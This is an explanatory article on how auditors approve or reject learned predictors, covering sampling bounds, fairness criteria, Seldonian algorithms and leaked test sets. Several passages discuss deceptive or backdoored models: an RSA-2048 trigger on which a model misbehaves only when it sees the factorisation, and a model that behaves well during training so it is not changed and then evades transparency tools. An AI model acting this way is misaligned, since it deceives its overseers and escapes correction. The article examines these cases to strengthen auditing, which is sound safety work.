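# Approving or Rejecting a Learned Predictor: How an Auditor Checks the Function Itself, and What Its Outputs Cannot Show

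## What the auditor decides: the predictor, the acceptable set and the verdict

Auditing a learned predictor means deciding whether a function produced by a machine-learning algorithm belongs to a set of functions that somebody is willing to accept. The task comes up wherever one party trains a model and another has to answer for its use. For example, a banking supervisor may have to answer for a lender's credit model, or a city for software that screens job applicants. The methods come from statistics, learning theory and software verification. Researchers who worry about very capable AI systems have also worked on the task for about ten years. They want assurance about every input a system might receive, because some failures are so bad that good average performance is not enough.

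Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. They distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the audited organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires from outside. Third-party auditors, such as regulators or journalists, have no contract with it. The auditor here is an external or third-party auditor who is independent of the learner, examines the predictor and answers "approve" or "reject".

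### The predictor and its test score

A predictor, h (the literature also calls it a hypothesis), is a function: for each input it fixes one output. Take a lender whose predictor reads 20 yes/no facts about an applicant and then grants or refuses the loan. One fact records whether the lender has verified the applicant's income. Another is a protected fact, say whether the applicant is a woman, on which the decision must not depend. Twenty yes/no facts allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different inputs, so the whole of h fits in a table of 1,048,576 rows, each ending in "grant" or "refuse". (Only the auditor approves or rejects.)

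A learning algorithm picks h from a hypothesis class, the set of functions it could have produced, using training data made up of past applications, each with the decision the lender regards as correct. A loss function assigns a number to each mistake, and the algorithm looks for an h with a small average loss. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the standard statement of the problem, which involves a hypothesis class H, a space X of examples, a loss ℓ(h, x) and a distribution D over X. The learner sees D only through independent random draws, and it should find an h in H that comes close to minimising the expected loss E[ℓ(h, x)] for x drawn from D. To check the result, the developer keeps some of the draws out of training as a held-out test. An h that errs on 2% of a large held-out test will probably err on about 2% of further draws from D.

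A predictor can have a low error on the held-out test and still break almost any particular rule. Suppose a rule forbids lending without verified income, one applicant in 1,000 lacks it, and the lender's records show that all such applicants were refused. Predictor h₁ grants all of these loans and classifies every other applicant correctly, so its test error is about 0.1%. Predictor h₂ refuses all of them but misclassifies 2% of the other applicants, so its test error is about 2%. h₁ has the lower error even though it breaks the rule at every opportunity. If the loan officers whose decisions supplied the labels had granted these loans, h₁ would have a perfect score.

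Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua trace failures of this sort to a loss that penalises the breach too lightly, or to a distribution that gives too little weight to the situations where the breach matters. More data cures neither, since even the exact minimiser of the expected loss can violate the requirement. Their illustration is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts slightly better than model B how a human would drift within a wide lane, and does worse at rare hazards. Hazards are so rare that a 50% probability of hitting one adds little to the average, so A can get the better score while being catastrophically the worse driver. (Their remedy, Aligned-PAC, replaces the single loss with a population of requirements, each with its own loss, distribution and threshold.)

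The implication fails in the other direction too. A predictor that refuses everybody never lends without verified income, and no lender would want it.

### The acceptable set, the verdict and the distance

The acceptable set, A, is the set of functions that the auditor would approve, and the criterion is the rule that defines it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) defines an alignment property in the same way, as a set of functions with at least one function inside it and at least one outside. Two criteria are enough for the loan predictor.

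Rule P: never grant a loan to an applicant without verified income.

Rule R: the answer never changes when the protected fact alone flips.

Rule P fixes the output in half of the table, 524,288 rows, and leaves the other half free, so 2^524,288 functions satisfy it. Rule R groups the rows into 524,288 pairs and requires the same output for both rows in a pair, so 2^524,288 functions satisfy it too, though most of these violate rule P. Some 2^262,144 functions satisfy both rules, including the predictor that refuses everybody.

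An auditor makes a false approval by approving a predictor outside A, and a false rejection by rejecting one inside it. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test and compare the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption, where whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. "False approval" and "false rejection" are clearer here than the usual statistical terms because their meanings don't depend on the presumption. A "false positive" is a false rejection if the predictor is presumed to comply, but a false approval if it is presumed not to.

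Some predictors miss A by a hair and others by a mile. The distance between two functions is the probability, under D, that they give different outputs:

dist(h, g) = Pr[h(x) ≠ g(x)], with x drawn from D.

The distance from h to A is the distance to the nearest function in A, and h is ε-far when that distance exceeds ε. For rule P, it equals the probability that a random applicant lacks verified income and gets the loan anyway. For rule R, the nearest function is found by changing h's output on the less probable row, under D, of each pair that disagrees, so the distance is at most 1/2 even if h breaks R on every pair. If D is uniform over the table, an h that grants one forbidden loan is at distance 1/1,048,576 from the functions that satisfy P. If D gives that applicant probability zero, h is at distance zero but still outside A. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the criterion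 is for, and an auditor who approves every function within ε of A has decided that it does not.

What the auditor can find out depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs on given inputs. These inputs may be a random sample from D or queries that the auditor chooses; Cen and Alur use "black-box access" to mean queries. White-box access adds the code, the weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer). Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence attributable to the system itself, exposes no trade secrets, and allows the same audit to work after the developer changes the training pipeline. They also list things it cannot show, such as what the developers intended or whether they followed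 good practice.

Suppose the auditor of the loan predictor queries 10,000 distinct inputs and finds nothing wrong. The other 1,038,576 rows are untested, and each could hold either output, so 2^1,038,576 functions fit the results. If half of the tested applicants lacked verified income, 519,288 of the untested rows concern such applicants, and only one in 2^519,288 of the fitting functions satisfies P. This fraction is not the probability that h satisfies P, because learning algorithms do not draw functions at random. An h that has refused 5,000 out of 5,000 such applicants very likely refuses most of the rest, but the results alone do not entail this. Confidence in it depends on either an assumption about how the test inputs were produced or knowledge of the hypothesis class.

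### Five kinds of criteria

It helps to sort criteria by what would show that a predictor fails them. The figures below are for the loan predictor and count the outputs that establish with certainty whether it meets a criterion. Where a criterion depends on a distribution D, we take D to be uniform.

| What the criterion constrains | Example | Fewest outputs that prove a breach | Fewest outputs that prove compliance |
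|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Rule P | 1 | 524,288 |
| A pair of outputs | Rule R | 2 | 1,048,576 |
| An average over D | The shares of loans granted to women and to men differ by at most 5 percentage points | 550,503 | 996,148 |
| The whole table | Some decision tree with at most eight leaves computes h | At least 9, often some hundreds | 1,048,576 |
| How the program computes the answer | The program never reads the protected fact | No number is enough | No number is enough |

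Rule R is one of many criteria on pairs. Another is monotonicity, which requires that an improvement in the applicant's file (income goes from unverified to verified, all else equal) never turns a grant into a refusal. Again, two rows together prove a breach, though neither is wrong alone.

A single loan cannot refute a criterion that concerns an average, such as statistical parity. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2022) defines statistical parity as a bound δ on the difference between two groups' chances of a favourable outcome, and the 5-point example takes δ = 0.05. To be certain of a breach, the auditor must have seen so many grants in one group and refusals in the other that the gap would exceed 5 points however the unseen rows were filled in. This requires seeing more than half the table, and certainty of compliance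 requires seeing nearly all of it. In practice nobody wants certainty, because a random sample estimates an average well and serves equally for approval and rejection. Laws tend to use criteria of this kind. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur examine at length, requires an independent auditor to test a hiring tool for disparate impact on protected groups before its first use and every year after.

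The fourth row concerns decision trees, which are flow charts that test one fact at a time and end in leaves that give the answer. A tree with eight leaves can separate any eight inputs from each other, so any eight results fit some such tree, and a refutation needs at least nine. There are about 1.4 × 10^14 ways to build an eight-leaf tree on 20 facts. If h disagrees with each of them on at least a tenth of the inputs, each random input contradicts any given tree with probability at least 0.1. After 310 random inputs, the expected number of trees that still fit is below one, so some list of 310 results rules out all of them. The list is short, but checking that it rules out every tree requires a search through the trees. Flipping any one output of a compliant table takes h out of A, because every leaf covers a multiple of 8,192 inputs and the number of grants must therefore be a multiple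 of 8,192.

The criterion in the last row of the table differs from the others because it picks out a set of programs, which A, as a set of functions, strictly cannot express. Suppose one program ignores the protected fact and another reads it, stores it and discards it. Their tables agree in all 1,048,576 rows, so even an exhaustive test of inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same distinction between properties that input and output determine and properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, and he holds that safety is a property of the first kind. That is not obvious for a lender, since the law may forbid using the protected fact as well as any effect of using it. Reading the code can still help the auditor check rule R. A program that never reads the protected fact satisfies the rule automatically, so a few lines of code may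 be enough to prove what would otherwise take a million queries. For programs in general, however, Rice's theorem rules out a method that always settles such questions from the code.

### Why rejection has a short proof and approval has none

A single applicant without verified income for whom the predictor outputs "grant" proves a breach of rule P. Such an input, or pair of inputs in the case of R, is a counterexample, and anybody with query access can rerun it. It does not matter whether the auditor found it by luck, through an employee's tip or after a month of searching. In his framework, Gumbau Mezquita adopts the convention that a single violation at any input puts the function outside the property.

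Approval, by contrast, is certain to be correct only if the auditor sees the output for every applicant without verified income. Suppose the auditor has seen the outputs of h, which obeys P, for all but one of these applicants. Let h′ be the same function except that it grants the last applicant the loan. The evidence is the same for both functions, so the auditor must give both the same verdict, and will either wrongly approve h′ or wrongly reject h. Choosing the queries cleverly, or basing each one on earlier answers, doesn't help, because h and h′ give the same answers on every row except the missing one. Random querying helps only a little, since 10,000 random queries among the 524,288 relevant rows miss a single violation 98% of the time.

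The verdict depends on Cen and Alur's presumption. An auditor who presumes compliance approves a predictor if nobody has found fault with it. If the auditor presumes a breach, the owner has to prove compliance, and outputs alone will not provide a short proof.

A short proof of a breach can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave well on every input except those that contain these primes. Anyone who has the primes can verify them with one multiplication and demonstrate the failure immediately. Without them, no auditor can produce the counterexample, but it may turn up in deployment as soon as somebody publishes the factorisation. This kind of trigger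 is possible in a model that reads arbitrary text, though not in a table over 20 facts.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a milder case, in which catastrophic inputs are too rare for a red team (people or programs who look for failures on purpose) to find even one. It proposes treating the red team as a process D that produces inputs x, and estimating Pr[C(M(x))], the probability that a check C marks the model's output M(x) as catastrophic. An auditor who approves whenever the estimate is below a small bound replaces a criterion about every output with one about an average. That may be the best criterion available, but a predictor that satisfies it can still violate the original one.

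### Criteria that exist only as a judge's answers

Rules P and R can each be written in one line. Very often nobody can write the rule down, but a competent person can look at a case and tell whether it is acceptable. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (first posted in 2016) starts from this situation. An agent produces a transcript of what it observed and did, and an oracle, such as a quality-assurance analyst, marks the transcript as catastrophic or not. The oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the observations were plausible ones that the agent should have been able to handle. During training, the learner may show the oracle any transcript, including invented ones. In operation, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure.

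With unlimited access to the oracle, the problem is easy in principle. One runs the agent in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a penalty, and repeats until none is left. Christiano notes that this process converges if the underlying learner is competent, but that the search is exponential. For the loan predictor, a human judge who spends ten seconds on each row needs about 2,900 hours to check the table. With 40 facts per applicant instead of 20, the same judge needs some 350,000 years. Christiano's practical substitute is a second model that acts as the environment and searches for ways to provoke a catastrophe. The hope is that if this adversary can't provoke one, none will occur naturally.

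The judge is also a weak point. Christiano concedes that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human, and he wants the judge to be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system it examines. He also assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A comment under *Learning with catastrophes* calls this a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything computable, then for every outcome the judge would condemn, some environment produces it no matter what the agent does, so A is empty. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decision, which requires a view about what the agent could have known.

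No single row of the loan table violates rule R, since both "grant" and "refuse" are allowed as long as the applicant's counterpart gets the same decision. A judge who sees one case at a time can therefore enforce R only by enforcing a stricter rule. Telukunta and Nadendla propose one such rule and ask whether a machine can learn it from the judge's answers.

In their model the human auditor carries a private rule f. Shown an input x and the system's output g(x), the auditor compares it with f(x) and answers "unfair" if the two differ by ε or more, "fair" otherwise. The system passes if the answer is "fair" for every x. From this follows a guarantee about pairs. Call a function individually fair if any two sufficiently similar people get outputs at most δ apart. If f is individually fair and g stays within ε of f everywhere, then the triangle inequality gives

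d(g(x₁), g(x₂)) ≤ d(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) + d(f(x₂), g(x₂)) < 2ε + δ

for any two similar people x₁ and x₂. On a credit score from 1 to 10, an auditor who tolerates deviations of less than one point and who scores similar applicants within one point of each other thereby ensures that the system scores them less than three points apart. But with only two outputs, as in the loan example, "closer than ε" can only mean "equal", and the acceptable set shrinks to the single function f. The auditor then condemns every departure from their own opinion, including those that rules P and R would permit.

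Since f is private, the platform that runs the audit has to estimate both f and the black-box system g. Telukunta and Nadendla give a theorem that this takes essentially the larger of the number of examples needed to learn f and the number needed to learn g. Their proof is invalid as written. It puts an upper bound on the probability that f and g are close, but a guarantee needs a lower bound. It also lets the three failure probabilities (for learning f, for learning g and for comparing the two estimates) add up to anything less than 2 + δ, where δ is now the permitted chance of failure. The standard argument fixes this. If all three steps succeed, f and g are close, so the three failure probabilities must add up to at most δ. This requires more examples than the theorem suggests.

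Their experiment reuses data that Dressel and Farid had collected about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Each of 400 crowd workers read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. Telukunta and Nadendla trained standard algorithms to reproduce each worker's answers, and the best of them, logistic regression, did so with more than 80% accuracy for 249 of the 400. The workers made their own predictions and were not asked whether COMPAS's outputs were fair. In principle, both tasks give the same information when there are only two possible outputs, because an auditor who calls one unfair reveals a preference for the other. It is an open question whether people would judge the same way if they saw the machine's answer first, and Telukunta and Nadendla mention anchoring, the tendency to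 be influenced by a figure one has just seen, among the biases of auditors.

Two of their findings bear on whether such a rule can serve as a criterion. None of the 400 workers treated similar defendants alike in every cluster of similar descriptions, though most did in 80 to 90% of them, so none met the strict premise of the fairness guarantee. An estimate of f that is right 80% of the time is also a poor substitute for a rule without exceptions. It could be wrong in some 210,000 rows of the loan table, where an auditor who used it would reject good predictors and approve bad ones without noticing.

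### Acceptability as a condition on a whole model

Christiano and Hubinger want a far more permissive criterion. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger adopts two conditions from Christiano for what "acceptable" should mean. First, a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward should be good enough. Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. Ordinary training is used to raise the average reward, while the acceptability criterion must hold without exception.

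The first condition requires the acceptable set A to exclude every predictor with a fault that good average performance could not excuse. The second requires A to still contain predictors nearly as good as the best ones outside it. In the loan example, rule P barely reduces performance if one applicant in 1,000 lacks verified income, because obeying it changes at most 0.1% of the decisions. Rule R may reduce performance more, depending on how much the protected fact predicts about repayment. Requiring an eight-leaf tree could reduce it a great deal, and requiring exact agreement with a private rule f excludes any predictor better than f.

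Hubinger's candidate criteria for acceptability are harder to define than a lending rule. He mentions corrigibility (roughly, the model lets people correct it), non-deception and myopia (roughly, the model does not look beyond its immediate task). A transcript may expose a lie, but finding none does not show that the model would be truthful elsewhere. Much of the proposal depends on Hubinger's hope that developers can stay competitive while using advanced machine learning only where there is a clear notion of what is acceptable.

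Hubinger expects any safe system to include a penalty for unacceptable behaviour in its loss, but gives reasons why this may not be enough. The penalty provides only an average-case guarantee, and only as long as deployment resembles training. A model that itself plans or searches might end up with an objective different from its loss, and pursue that objective competently in new situations. It might even behave well during training to avoid being changed.

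So he turns to an adversary that searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, but in the RSA-2048 example the adversary cannot construct such an input. Christiano suggests letting it submit a description instead, such as "an input that contains the factorisation", which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input. Hubinger adds a weighting by how likely the described situation is to occur in deployment. Someone must then estimate how the model would behave on an input that nobody can feed to it. Because this cannot be tested by querying the model, Hubinger makes much of his scheme depend on transparency tools, which are used to examine the model's internals, and on how well they work against a model that is trying to deceive them.

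## Approving from a random sample of outputs

An auditor who cannot see every output can use a random sample to make it unlikely that a predictor with many violations is approved. The auditor draws m inputs independently from D, runs h on each and approves only if no output breaks the rule. The calculation below assumes that the owner fixed h before the auditor drew the inputs and that the learning algorithm never saw those inputs.

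### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose h breaks the rule with probability ε on a random input from D. A single check misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so m independent checks all miss it with probability

(1 − ε)^m.

A predictor with error rate ε has a (1 − ε)^m chance of passing m random checks without an error. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the auditor needs m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − ε), or roughly 3/ε. If the predictor wrongly grants a loan to every applicant without verified income, and one applicant in 1,000 lacks it, then ε = 1/1,000 and the auditor has a 95% chance of finding an error in 2,995 checks. If it grants only one in 1,000 of those loans, ε falls to one in a million and the auditor needs about 3 million checks for the same chance.

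For rule P, the auditor can run the predictor on far fewer applicants, because each applicant's file already shows whether their income is verified. Of 3 million random applicants, only about 3,000 could expose a breach, so the auditor can skip the rest. This shortcut requires knowing in advance where a breach can occur, so it isn't available to a judge who recognises a breach only on seeing it.

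The 95% describes the test, not any particular predictor that passed it. Suppose that of every 100 predictors submitted, 99 break the rule at a rate of 1/1,000 and one never does. About five of the 99 pass, and so does the one that never breaks the rule, so about five of the six approvals are wrong.

The test can also be too harsh if the auditor would tolerate a violation rate well below 1/1,000. A predictor that breaks the rule on 1 in 10,000 inputs fails the test of 2,995 checks 26% of the time. If the auditor allows one violation in the sample, the same protection requires about 4,740 checks, and this predictor fails only 8% of the time.

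Rule R compares two rows, and a random sample seldom contains both. If D is uniform over the loan table, 2,995 random rows include only about four complete pairs. To test R properly, the auditor has to flip the protected fact and run the predictor again, which makes the second input a chosen query.

### Averages

Hoeffding's inequality is the standard tool for a criterion on an average. If m independent values lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²), and the same bound applies to the probability that it falls below it by t or more. For the difference between the averages of two groups, with n values from each, the bound is exp(−nt²).

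A criterion might require that the shares of loans granted to women and to men differ by at most 5 percentage points. The auditor samples 7,490 women and 7,490 men, and approves the predictor if the observed gap is at most 3 points. A predictor whose true gap exceeds 5 points then passes with probability at most 5%, and one whose true gap is at most 1 point passes with probability at least 95%. If the true gap is between these values, the verdict depends partly on chance. The auditor accepts a small risk of error in order to check 14,980 outputs instead of the 996,148 needed to be certain of compliance. Halving the margin on either side of the 3-point threshold, from 2 points to 1, would require four times as many applicants.

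Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare violations. An auditor who used it to show that rule P fails on at most one input in 1,000 would need about 1.5 million clean checks, compared with 2,995 by direct calculation. The inequality allows for the fluctuations of a rate near one half, which are far larger than those of a rate near zero. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) states the standard result in a form that covers both cases. The number of fresh samples needed to estimate a failure rate s to within α grows in proportion to min(s, 1 − s)/α², which is about 1/α² when s is near one half and about 1/α when s is as small as α.

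These verdicts all hold only for D. If no input is more than c times as probable under a new distribution as under D, the violation rate can grow at most c-fold. Suppose the lender starts advertising to self-employed people, and the share of applicants without verified income rises from one in 1,000 to one in 10. If the mix of files within that group stays the same, each such file becomes 100 times as probable, and a guarantee of at most one violation in 1,000 weakens to at most one in 10. For inputs that have probability zero under D, the sample gives no bound. Applicants who discover a trick for getting a loan will submit inputs that honest applicants rarely produce.

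### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Suppose an authority will tolerate one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. If each hour counts as one check, the auditor needs 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running in parallel. This is a classic argument about safety-critical software, and it applies however well the program is written, so even a perfect program would need a test that long.

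A shorter test supports a weaker claim. Suppose the auditor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is T/(T + t). So after 10,000 hours without a failure, the probability of another 10,000 is one in two, and the probability of another billion is about one in 100,000. Someone who claims more must be relying on other knowledge, such as the design of the system or a proof about its code. This is legitimate, but that knowledge then provides most of the evidence and deserves most of the scrutiny. If a failure in hour 9,000 leads to a fix, the result is a new program, and the count restarts at zero unless somebody can show that the fix did no harm.

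A computer can often run a learned predictor on 3 million loan files quickly, but the auditor lacks enough realistic files and enough people to judge the outputs. A lender with 100,000 applications a year would take 30 years to receive 3 million, and a person who spends ten seconds judging each output would need about 8,300 hours. The auditor can generate artificial files instead, but the verdict then applies only to the distribution they are drawn from. A failure rate of one in a million is also not always low, since a system that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

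### Seldonian algorithms: a learner that can decline to answer

A developer can run the acceptance test inside the learning algorithm, so that the algorithm outputs only predictors that have passed. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed a framework for such algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call the algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels.

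The user supplies a function g that is positive when a predictor behaves undesirably, and a permitted failure probability δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

Pr[g(predictor) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the only source of chance is the draw of the training data. The algorithm first splits these data into two parts. In a step called candidate selection, it uses the first part to choose a single predictor that should perform well and is likely to pass the coming test. It then runs the safety test on the second part, where it computes an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

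For rule P, g could be the violation rate minus 1/1,000, with δ = 0.05. The algorithm would set aside 2,995 applicants, choose a candidate predictor using the rest of the data, and return it only if it breaks the rule for none of those set aside. Candidate selection searches for a predictor that does well on the data it uses, and the best of many candidates has probably been lucky on that data. The search doesn't use the applicants set aside, so the (1 − ε)^m calculation applies to them. Candidate selection may take into account the form of the safety test, but not its data.

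The guarantee depends on the algorithm being allowed to answer "no solution found." According to UMass' *AI Safety*, the project's own website, a user may ask for something impossible, such as meeting several incompatible definitions of fairness at once, or may ask for high confidence from very little data. An algorithm that always had to return a predictor would sometimes have to return a bad one. However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that an algorithm is useful, because one that always answers "no solution found" never returns a bad predictor and so satisfies the constraint.

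Training a more accurate predictor does not always make it fair. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of the same work, gives an example. Two equally large groups of job applicants have average aptitudes of 1 and −1, with a spread of 1 around each average. A résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise, and a straight line predicts aptitude from the score alone. The line with the smallest mean squared error multiplies the score by 2/3. On average, its predictions are a third of a point too low for the first group and a third of a point too high for the second. In 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants, the difference between the groups' average errors averaged 0.67, and it would stay there with infinite data. The preprint wrongly claims that no curve predicts better than this line. The best predictor is slightly curved, but it still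 gives a difference of about 0.65. Accuracy and the fairness criterion conflict here, so someone has to impose the criterion separately.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting grade averages from nine entrance exams. Three standard learning algorithms made predictions that were too high for men and too low for women, a difference of about 0.3 points on a 4-point scale, according to UMass. Two Seldonian variants, set to keep the difference within 0.05 with 95% probability, did so and never returned "no solution found". In a second experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0 under each of five definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian classifiers reliably enforced all five. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

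The paper calls the variants in its first experiment quasi-Seldonian because their safety test rests on assumptions that are reasonable but false, such as that an average follows a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need that assumption, but because errors on a 4-point scale can range from −4 to 4, it would need more than 76,000 students of each sex to certify a difference of 0.05. The bell-curve assumption works well for grades but can fail badly for rare violations, because the usual test (Student's t-test) estimates uncertainty from the variation in the sample, and a sample without violations has no variation. Ten clean loan files would give an upper bound of zero on the violation rate, and the auditor would approve the predictor. Yet a predictor that breaks rule P once in 500 applications would produce ten clean files 98% of the time.

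A third experiment tested insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The function g compares each new dosing policy with the current one, and the algorithm may change the policy only with enough confidence that low blood sugar will not become more common. A standard algorithm often produced policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did this in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. By the calculation at the start of this section, 200 trials without a failure rule out a failure probability above about 1.5%. That is consistent with a small δ, but the trials all used a simulator, and the researchers did not intend the algorithm for clinical use.

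*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lists several extensions of the method. In 2019 Metevier and colleagues adapted it to contextual bandits, algorithms that choose an action for each case and learn only from that action's result. In 2022 Giguere and colleagues extended the guarantees to populations whose composition changes between training and deployment, which addresses one cause of the problem with D described above. None of this covers behaviour that the user did not think to forbid, a limit that Thomas and colleagues state.

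An independent auditor can hold the safety test data and run the test, while the owner selects the candidate. Nobody then has to trust the owner's claim to have kept the test data separate from the data used for selection. If the owner submits a second candidate after a rejection, the auditor needs to use new data or correct for reusing the old data.

### Drawing the requirements at random too

A Seldonian algorithm tests every constraint on the user's list. Aligned-PAC, the framework of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, is for intentions too broad for anyone to list every requirement they imply, so the auditor samples the requirements. The predictor meets a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) if its expected loss ℓ under the distribution D is at most the threshold τ. For the lender, one requirement might cover applicants without verified income, count each grant as a loss of 1 and set τ = 0.001. Another might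 cover self-employed applicants, count wrong decisions and set τ = 0.05. A distribution 𝒯 gives the probability of drawing each requirement.

The developer trains on some requirements from 𝒯, and the auditor wants to know whether success on these carries over to the rest. Let r be the predictor's expected loss on a requirement. The requirement's score is (r − τ)² if r exceeds τ and zero otherwise, so an excellent result on one requirement can't make up for a failure on another. The auditor estimates the average score over 𝒯 minus the average over the training requirements. If this gap is large, the predictor does worse over 𝒯 than its training results suggest. A small gap is reassuring only if the training scores are also small.

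The simplest estimator draws N fresh requirements from 𝒯 and N from the training list, and tests each on k new examples. To get the gap right to within ε, except with probability δ, it is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The training requirements need the same number of examples, for a total of 70,120. The auditor needs a large N because requirements differ, and k examples for each because a score from a small sample is too high on average. Suppose a predictor's loss is a fair coin flip and the threshold is 1/2. Its true score is zero, but with 10 examples the estimated score averages 0.0125, and averaging over more such requirements does not reduce it.

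An auditor working to an accuracy of 0.1 can miss large violations, because the scores are squares. A predictor that exceeds every threshold by 0.3 (for example, a violation rate of 35% where the limit is 5%) has an average score of 0.09, which the auditor cannot reliably tell from zero. To detect an excess of 0.05 on every requirement, the auditor needs ε of about 0.0025. By the formula, that takes 5.6 million fresh requirements and about 4.5 billion examples.

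Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a multilevel estimator for which the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. The auditor scores a very large number of requirements on one example each, and estimates how the average score would change with two examples per requirement, with four, and so on. For each correction, the auditor takes a new requirement, scores it on all its examples, and subtracts the average of the scores on the two halves of that sample. These corrections shrink quickly as the samples grow, so only a few requirements need large samples. No method can beat 1/ε² in the worst case, for requirements or for examples. With the constants in the proof, however, the multilevel estimator needs about 4 million examples and a million fresh requirements at ε = 0.1, and it uses fewer examples than the 1/ε³ method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

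An auditor who wants a verdict and not an estimate can use far fewer examples with a version of the clean-sample test. The auditor draws n requirements, tests each on k examples, and approves the predictor only if its average loss on every sampled requirement is within the threshold. With n = 60 and k = 35, or 2,100 examples in all, a predictor passes with probability at most 5% if its true loss is more than 0.1 above the threshold on more than a tenth of all requirements. But the test can reject good predictors. One whose true losses are exactly at the thresholds will almost certainly fail on some requirement by chance, and Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing only if the true losses are at least about 0.32 below the thresholds. Testing more examples per requirement would narrow that margin.

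All these guarantees are relative to 𝒯, which somebody has to write. If 𝒯 contains many near-duplicate requirements, a predictor can do well on most of them and still fail at something that few of them cover. A sample can also easily miss a requirement with little weight. If rule P is one of 10,000 equally weighted requirements, a sample of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it, and even a sample of 3,506 has a 70% chance of missing it. A rule that must hold therefore needs its own test, separate from the random sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements, since few organisations can write 3,506 by hand, but they warn that the generator and the learner may share blind spots. A generator that adapts to the predictor's weaknesses may find better requirements, but the theorems would no longer apply because they assume a fixed 𝒯.

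### When the owner may have seen the test set

The discussion so far assumes a fresh sample. This is hard to ensure for a model trained on much of the internet, because the test questions or their sources may be in the training data. A hidden test set can also leak through a break-in or repeated use. Talwar asks what an auditor can still conclude if the learner had the whole test set, including the correct answers, and may have produced any function.

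Two predictors can both give the correct answer on every input in the leaked test set, while on all other inputs one is always right and the other always wrong. The auditor sees the same outputs from both, so must report the same estimated error rate for both. For at least one of them, that estimate is off by at least half the probability of an input outside the test set. If D is uniform over the loan table and the test set has 10,000 rows, more than 99% of the probability lies outside it, so no method can guarantee an estimate within 0.495 of the true error rate. An auditor who ignored the outputs and always reported an error rate of 50% would have nearly as good a guarantee, since that estimate is never off by more than 0.5.

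The argument no longer holds if the test set contains most of the inputs the predictor will receive in use. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which many users will ask for the price of a monthly pass. If the chatbot has memorised the answer, it will also answer those users correctly, so an auditor who removed the question because it had leaked would discard relevant evidence. Talwar calls a distribution amenable to the extent that a small number of inputs account for most of its probability, and proves that a leaked test set allows accurate evaluation for these distributions and, except in trivial cases, for no others.

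For amenable distributions, the auditor divides the sample in two, records the predictor's outputs on the first part, and uses the second to measure how often each input occurs. Any input in the second part that did not occur in the first counts as a failure. This method needs a much larger sample. Suppose 95% of loan applications fall into 100 types, with the files in each type identical in all 20 facts. To estimate an error rate to within 0.2, with 90% confidence, Talwar's bound requires about 74,000 leaked examples, whereas 38 fresh ones would be enough. Part of the difference arises because the bound is looser than necessary. But Talwar shows that some dependence on the number of common inputs is unavoidable, because a learner who knows D can place its errors on inputs that happen to be rarer in the sample than in D.

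The auditor does not need to know in advance whether D is amenable. A refined version of the method uses the sample to estimate how concentrated D is, and gives an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with high probability for every distribution. If D is spread out, the bound is close to 1 and the auditor has no grounds for approval.

It is less clear how many real distributions qualify. Talwar cites a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit in which the 10,000 most common words account for nearly 93% of the text, so a system that reads single words aloud is a good candidate. Talwar also cites a finding that more than 30% of prompts to ChatGPT fall under one of 66 tasks. This is weaker support, because two prompts for the same task are still different inputs, and a model that has memorised one may fail on the other. The theorem would apply only if the model treated all prompts within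 a task alike.

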